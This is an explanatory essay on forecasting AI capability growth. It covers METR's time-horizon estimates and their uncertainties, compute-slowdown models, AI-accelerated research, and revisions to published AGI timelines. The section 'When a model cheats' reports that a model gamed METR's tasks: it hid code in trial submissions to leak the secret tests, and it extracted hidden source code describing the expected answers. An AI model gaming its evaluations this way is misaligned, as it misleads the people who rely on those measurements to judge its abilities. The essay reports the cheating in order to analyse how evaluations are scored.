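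METR fits the curve by choosing the level and slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR groups them into families and reduces their weight. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each sample, and measures how much the results vary.

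### Why the estimate loosens near the longest tasks

The tasks used for Opus 4.6 take a person at most about 30 hours. GPT-4, with a horizon of a few minutes, failed many longer tasks, and those failures determined the lower part of its curve. For Opus 4.6, most of the lower half of the curve lies beyond the longest task, so the fit extrapolates it from the upper half, which includes results on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

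A model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and these failures weigh heavily in the fit. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts about 7.5 times as much as one where it predicts 60%. The easy failures make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing them steepened the curve and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

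An ordinary benchmark behaves differently when models outgrow it. On MMLU, an older general-knowledge test with errors in about 6.5% of its questions, the leading models' scores bunch together just below 93%. A time horizon has no maximum score, so the interval widens instead. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours is apparently METR's figure from before it corrected a mistake in the fit.)

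Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

### Five ways to get a different number

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation) that METR had set too high, making every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20%. The mistake therefore affected the trend as well as the latest point. If the newest horizons fell by 20% and those from the start of 2024 stayed the same, METR's doubling time since 2024 would rise from 88.6 days to about 92.

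METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fitted curve. In some, occasional failures on easy tasks had little effect on the curve, and others assumed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

To see which curve predicts best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest. The version that predicted best gave all models the same slope. It put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the published 12 hours, which is a good reason to treat the published value as a high estimate.

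About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from five machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 never did.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the five tasks. Each of the five involves optimising some program or model as far as possible, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

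People vary a lot in how long they take to complete the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length. If nobody completed a task under timed conditions, METR's researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four.

Random errors of this kind don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose times are too high. A model that solves these tasks therefore looks better than it is. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

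METR also used a method called SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the 50% horizon by a little over half on average, so removing the original noise should lower it by about a third. METR estimates a reduction of 25% to 40% with its standard curve. It considers this range very rough because individual simulations gave anything from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon.

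METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any decision about the analysis. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and they also differ in subject and in how well defined they are. The tasks that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the result. The published interval includes this uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in each direction. Most of the alternatives above give results inside that interval.

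### What the errors are worth in months

An error in the level moves a crossing date by the number of doublings it represents. At a doubling time of four months, the errors for Opus 4.6 convert as follows:

| Source of error | 50% horizon | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation mistake | up to 20% lower | 1.3 months |
| Choice of curve | varies 1.5-fold | 2.3 months |
| Noise in human times | 25–40% lower | 1.7 to 2.9 months |
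| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3 months |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 4.7 months |
| One task added or removed | 8 to 20 hours | 5.3 months |
| Published interval | 5 to 66 hours | 15 months |

These errors are large for near-term forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, described earlier, had a median of 24 hours and a range from 15 to 40. That entire range lies within the interval for one model, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, AI had passed her median several months before the model came out, but if its horizon was 5 hours, AI was still nine months away from reaching it.

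A threshold 20 doublings away takes 80 months to reach, so the same 15-month spread is less than a fifth of the wait. Uncertainty about the growth rate or the shape of the curve matters more at that distance.

The spread is larger if the last point also sets the growth rate, because its error then affects both the starting level and the rate. Suppose we draw a line from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes in November 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The next table shows the months from February 2026 until three thresholds, depending on where Opus 4.6's true value lies in its interval.

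| Threshold | If 5 hours | If 12 hours | If 66 hours | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 21 | 13 | 4 | 18 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 37 | 26 | 13 | 23 |
| Ten working years | 51 | 38 | 22 | 29 |

The spread now grows the further the three lines are extended, because their doubling times differ (4.2, 3.5 and 2.7 months). The last model has less effect on a fit through many models, though it matters more when the fit covers a short window.

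Errors that affect every model alike don't change the slope of the trend line. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's completion times were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to nearly five months of progress.

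METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer. This increase partly offsets METR's adjustments for noise, so the case for lowering recent horizons is weaker than the March note alone suggests.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the programmers who did the short tasks would have needed. The horizons of recent models would then be underestimated, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

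### When a model cheats

In June 2026, the result for one model depended mainly on a scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

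METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheated attempts. Scoring every cheated attempt as a failure gives a lower estimate than scoring it as a success. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes almost 11 months to grow from 11.3 to 71 hours, and more than 18 months to grow from 11.3 to 270 hours. The two higher estimates are also well beyond the length of the longest task, so they depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's performance.

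None of the scoring rules is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding the attempt changes the mix of tasks. METR adds that the instructions given to the model can affect how often it cheats. A forecaster who adds GPT-5.6 Sol to a chart should state which rule was used, because the choice makes more difference than all the statistical adjustments to Opus 4.6 combined.

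### Longer tasks and judgement

METR's report of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. METR has added much longer tasks, which is the remedy when a curve extends beyond its data. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage.

METR also added tasks that no program can score. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged the results. They found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Yet there has been progress even here. On evaluation design, METR describes the best models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". (The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR.)

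These verdicts are hard to use in a forecast. Moving from below a threshold to just above it in a year shows improvement, but it doesn't give a doubling time, and nobody knows how many such steps separate a passable evaluation from a useful one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

The mix of tests had already changed by September, when METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release. METR used five tasks, including one on rating conceptual arguments and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and a time horizon on software tasks is only part of the evidence for that.

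### Are horizons shorter on real work?

A precise measurement on METR's tasks could still be a poor guide to what AI can do in a job. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to tell us much. Most of his examples of how they differ from real jobs come from METR's own paper. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes.

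Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes a more specific argument from companies' own data, comparing 80% horizons. The figures mentioned earlier, about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, are 1/41 and 1/33 of the benchmark-based estimates, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly six and nine hours. At a four-month doubling time, gaps of that size equal 20 to 21 months of growth.

Part of the gap is because METR times people who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, a three- to fourfold gap would remain unexplained, or about seven to eight months.

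OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also allows a rough check at the 50% level, because it gives the share of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own in two ranges of task length. Two success rates are enough to solve METR's formula for a level and a slope. The last two rows of the table give the results when the tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

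| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which fits Naam's finding that progress at OpenAI was slow between June and October. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so the curve of success rate against task length flattened. Whether real-world progress looks fast or slow therefore depends partly on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

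The 80% figures in this calculation are sensitive to small changes in the measured success rates, because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have barely changed. Naam's estimate is better grounded because OpenAI also published results for other task lengths, but it includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests.

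The gap is smaller at 50% success. Benjamin Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which is 14 to 18 times the 2.2 hours implied here. This is a gap of 15 to 17 months.

A single horizon for real work also averages over very different jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis. The average rises without any improvement in the models if researchers hand over more of the work that agents do well, and it understates improvement if they respond to better models by assigning harder problems. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people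 considerable effort to fix.

For a forecaster, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If real-work horizons are always a thirtieth of benchmark horizons, every threshold arrives about 20 months later than the benchmark trend implies. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for a fixed ratio, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer for each successive threshold. The OpenAI data support this at 80% success but show much less widening at 50%, and seven months is too short to settle the question.

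## What if growth slows or speeds up on the way?

The crossing formula assumes that a trend continues at the same rate until it reaches its ceiling. Growth that depends on investment usually slows earlier, because each increase in scale requires projects that take longer to build and are harder to finance. But AI could speed up growth, since developers now use it for part of the research that improves it.

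### Why bigger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of AI companies' computing power would soon slow, largely because of lead times. The more a developer wants to spend on compute, the slower the project it has to wait for:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
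| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors aren't certain of the returns, and the sums are enormous. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in stages, checking what each stage earns before they pay for the next. Longer lead times then slow the whole trend, because each stage starts only after the one before it. If investors were certain of the returns, they could order everything at once and wait only for the slowest item.

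Edelman and Ho's best guess is that a tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that total was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, the 67-fold rise to $1 trillion would take 5.3 years, until around 2030. Allowing for lead times, Edelman and Ho put it around 2035.

A delay of one year for every factor of ten accumulates from one stage to the next. Suppose OpenAI doubles its compute at each stage and the first doubling takes the usual 10.5 months. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so each one takes 0.3 years longer than the last. Six doublings are less than two orders of magnitude, but together they take 4.5 years longer than they would at a constant rate, which is close to the published estimate.

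In this simple version, the result depends heavily on how often investors stop to check. If they expanded tenfold at each stage, the total delay would be less than a year. The lead times are also uncertain. Edelman and Ho think it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which would reduce the 4.5 years to 1.5. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the funding, but Edelman and Ho doubt that such shortcuts can prevent a slowdown altogether.

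The half of their argument about investors has weakened since 2025. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8x in 2026 when he wrote. A company with that kind of revenue can commit to the next stage sooner, but the revenue doesn't make a chip factory any faster to build.

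Lead times limit a company's total compute more directly than they limit the size of its largest training run. In 2025, Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of the total. If they were right, that source of growth will run out in 2026 or 2027.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if compute grows half as fast, METR's time horizons will also grow half as fast.

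Their derivation starts from two assumptions. The first is that a model's 50% time horizon, *Y*, depends on its effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *C* is training compute and *A* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *A* doubles, developers get as much from one operation as they used to get from two. *F* can be almost any smooth function.

The second assumption comes from the economics of innovation, and describes how fast algorithms improve:

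yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, while *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* turns the improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

This growth rate tends to correct itself. If algorithms improve faster than the experiments can sustain, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and progress slows down. If they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. It settles where numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which means

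growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

While compute grows as fast as it has been, half of any deviation disappears within months.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so the growth rate of *A* × *C* is the sum of the two separate rates. The horizon grows at that sum multiplied by an elasticity, *ε*, which is the percentage increase in the horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate *g* as the total, and

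growth rate of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

The last step relies on the historical record from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since *λ*/*β* is fixed, *ε* must have been constant too. If *ε* stays constant, horizon growth will remain proportional to compute growth.

Compute enters this formula twice because larger training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms both use it. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 through training and by another 2.7 through better algorithms, or by 7.7 in total. OpenAI's record suggests a slightly stronger effect, since its compute and its models' horizons have grown at nearly the same rate.

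### The test on Llama and Qwen

The derivation implies that models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. For Llama, they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. They inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

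A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The ratio of training data to model size, which affects how efficiently a model uses its compute, therefore differed between sizes. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

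The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two families, and some of the flattening remained. A curve that bends slightly explained 97%. The test also doesn't check the second assumption, because it holds algorithms fixed. Any other theory with a constant *ε* would pass it just as well.

A more serious problem is that the horizon's growth rate may not have been constant. Epoch AI's tests, described earlier, found that several measures of capability grew faster in 2024, but Epoch estimates that training compute has grown at a steady 5x a year since 2020. The proportional rule fits both findings only if experimental compute sped up, or if the horizon made a one-off jump that had little to do with compute.

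### Why distant thresholds slip the most

To turn the rule into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used the company's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, they assumed it would keep growing at its 2029 to 2030 rate.

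A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

Higher thresholds are delayed more because more of the journey takes place at the slower speed. Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours at the end of November 2026 and doubles every four months until the start of 2029, and that growth then falls to a third of its former rate. The dates become:

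| Threshold | Constant growth | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | August 2027 | August 2027 | none |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | October 2028 | none |
| Ten working years | November 2029 | September 2031 | 22 months |
| A hundred working years | January 2031 | January 2035 | 4 years |

From the start of 2029, progress that would have taken one month on the original trend takes three. Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as choosing a longer task, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon and has more growing to do. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, the last row also gives the dates for ten working years at 80% reliability.

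If *ε* falls as compute grows, as the flattening may indicate, the delays become longer. Whitfill and colleagues found that in that case a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

Their headline dates are already outdated, though, because they assumed a doubling time of seven months and the newest figure is about half that. At the newer rate, going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would take less than a year. That is before the slowdown they modelled, so the slowdown should not delay it. The slowdown still matters for thresholds of a working year or more, and for high reliability.

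### What higher spending plans would change

OpenAI has since raised its spending projections, according to press reports in July and September 2026. In the model, more spending brings the dates forward. If total research compute is twice as large in every future year, the horizon is roughly twice as long at any given date. A threshold is then reached seven months earlier at the old doubling time of seven months, and 21 months earlier once growth has fallen to a third of its former rate. The extra spending therefore has the largest effect on the dates that the slowdown delayed most.

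The one exception comes from how the forecast continues after 2030. Suppose a new plan raises spending 50% above the old plan in 2029 but only 20% above it in 2030. OpenAI would have more compute in both years, but its compute would grow more slowly in 2030. If compute was going to grow 1.6x that year, it would now grow 1.28x. The forecast extends that rate indefinitely, even though one year's growth in a company's financial plan is a weak basis for projecting the following decade. Every later doubling would therefore take almost twice as long, and very distant thresholds would move later despite the higher spending.

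Extra spending also counts in the model only if it buys compute for training and experiments, not for serving customers. A developer whose products are selling well may spend most of a larger budget on running them. And if chips are scarce, part of the extra money will go to higher prices rather than more chips.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiments and not on labour, so their model rules out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. They also checked a case in which human researchers matter. If OpenAI's staff kept growing about 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could change the result much more, because a developer can increase AI labour far faster than it can hire people.

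The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, which measured a speed-up of 1.9 times. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls that figure very uncertain.

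Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the measured speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative analysis choices, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Something two years away at the old rate would be 22 months away at 1.1 times, 17 months at 1.4, 13 months at 1.9 and 8 months at 2.9. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

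A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up may be the same one OpenAI had a year earlier, rather than a result of AI assistance. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, also about twofold. The commenter argues that if AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

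The two accounts overlap, since METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. They disagree about what keeps progress fast today, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on that question. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

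### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the researchers' output. Her calculation uses the same ingredients as Whitfill and colleagues' model:

1. Effective compute grows through training compute and through algorithms. If the first keeps its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. She uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for causes other than AI.
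2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute is unchanged, the increase in labour has to be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the researchers need still more help to sustain it. Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times, with a wide margin.

The second step is sensitive to how much weight labour is given. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts this weight at about two thirds instead of half, which lowers the range to between 3 and 5 times.

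Direct measurements of the researchers' speed-up are poor. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That is close to Cotra's number, but METR considered the answers very weak evidence. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In all of his models, the average researcher's output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

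Cotra's third step means that, in the equation for algorithmic progress, making researchers permanently ten times as productive speeds up progress only for a while. The extra progress makes new ideas harder to find, so growth drifts back towards its old rate. Progress stays fast only if the help from AI keeps increasing. Cotra expects it to, because better models speed up the work on their successors. She notes that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

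### Can the loop sustain itself?

Whether such a loop can keep going without more compute depends on how much each improvement in algorithms raises the productivity of AI researchers and how much harder it makes the next improvement. With the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues cite, progress would hold its speed only if every doubling of *A* roughly tripled the productivity of research labour.

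In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam's reasons were that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, and that faster progress needs exponentially more money and compute. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from an economic model, finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

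Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's study two months later weakened that point, at least for Anthropic. It didn't refute his argument about diminishing returns, because a doubling of speed at one company is compatible with a feedback loop that weakens over time. noahpinion reports a reply from Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within about three years. He expects models to do well at AI research for the same reason, which is that persistence lets them find many overlooked ideas.

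The disagreement is partly about how well labour can replace experiments. In Cotra's calculation, a hundred times as much labour makes up for having only a hundredth of the experimental compute, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, no amount of labour makes up for any lost compute. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident. If experiments become the limit, a compute slowdown around 2028 would restrain AI systems doing research as well as human researchers.

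### A forecast in two parts

A possible slowdown makes a forecast lopsided. Suppose a forecaster's dates would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year if growth stayed constant, but growth falls to a third of its former rate at the start of 2029. Dates before 2029 don't change, and each later date ends up three times as far from the start of 2029.

| Median with constant growth | Chance of crossing before 2029 | 10th percentile | New median | 90th percentile |
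|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 69% | March 2027 | mid-2028 | May 2031 |
| Mid-2029 | 31% | March 2028 | mid-2030 | May 2034 |
| Mid-2030 | 7% | August 2029 | mid-2033 | May 2037 |

In the first row, most of the probability falls before the slowdown, so the median doesn't change. The rest is spread over a long tail. Moving the original curve one year later shifts the median by two years, and another year shifts it by three.

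A small change in the growth rate therefore greatly shifts the dates for thresholds beyond the point where growth slows. A horizon of ten working years is nine doublings from a 40-hour horizon at the end of November 2026. With the slowdown, doubling times of three, four and five months put the crossing in June 2029, September 2031 and December 2033. Each extra month of doubling time delays the crossing by 27 months, compared with nine months if the growth rate stayed constant.

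Uncertainty about AI-driven acceleration can split a forecast in a similar way. Suppose the crossing comes around mid-2028, give or take six months, if acceleration continues, and around the start of 2034, give or take two years, if compute slows first. The median forecast is early 2029 if the fast scenario has a 55% probability, and spring 2031 if it has 45%. A change of ten percentage points moves the median by more than two years because the median falls between the two scenarios, where a crossing is unlikely under either.

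The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a forecast with this kind of tail in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against plans that work only if the early date is right, partly because companies or governments might decide to limit the pace. For forecasts like these, the probability of crossing the threshold before the slowdown, and the expected date otherwise, tell readers more than a single median.

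## Why do published forecasts move so much within a year?

Forecasters often move their dates by years within a few months. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes how timelines shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and lengthened in the second half of that year. They shortened again in 2026. Some of these revisions followed new evidence about AI, and others followed changes in how forecasters analysed existing evidence.

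### How two forecasters' dates changed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, posts regular updates that show how its forecasts have changed. It forecasts several milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
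- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The table gives the median dates of two of its forecasters.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| | Early 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Automated coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
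| | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder moved about two years earlier between December and August. Lifland's date for a superhuman researcher moved about three years earlier over less than three months around November.

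Comparing dates for different milestones, or different summaries of one forecast, can make a revision look larger or smaller than it was. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's 2030 median suggests a slip of three years, although his median had moved by only two. AI Futures Project says in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspaper reports about the changes contained substantial errors.

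On Metaculus, a website where the public posts and updates forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later over roughly the same year in which the AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier. The two shifts don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different milestones. Definitions can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

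### Which revisions came from new evidence?

In December 2025, the forecast dates moved later mainly because the analysis changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before AI can do all the coding. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence since April did. A reader who saw only the later dates could easily have concluded that AI progress had slowed.

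Lifland had partly allowed for such a correction. In April 2025 the old model gave him a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own forecast was 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found.

**April 2026.** AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four main reasons for moving the automated coder earlier:

- The group switched to METR's new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.
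- It added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

The crossing formula gives a rough idea of how much the last two changes mattered. The next table starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. A three-year horizon is then 12.3 doublings away, and a one-year horizon is 10.7 away. The last two columns assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

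| First doubling | Three years, constant growth | One year, constant growth | Three years, accelerating | One year, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | September 2031 | January 2031 | June 2029 | March 2029 |
| 4.5 months | September 2030 | February 2030 | October 2028 | August 2028 |
| 4 months | March 2030 | September 2029 | July 2028 | May 2028 |

At a constant doubling time of four months, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. The shorter doubling time brings it forward by 16 to 18 months. On the accelerating curve, the lower threshold brings the date forward by only two or three months, and the shorter doubling time by 10 or 11. The doubling time therefore mattered more on both curves. Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the post doesn't mention Lifland lowering his threshold.

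Very little of the change came directly from new measurements. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1.7 times as long as that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. A 5.5-month doubling time implies a factor of 1.4 over that period, so the new model was less than two months ahead of the old trend.

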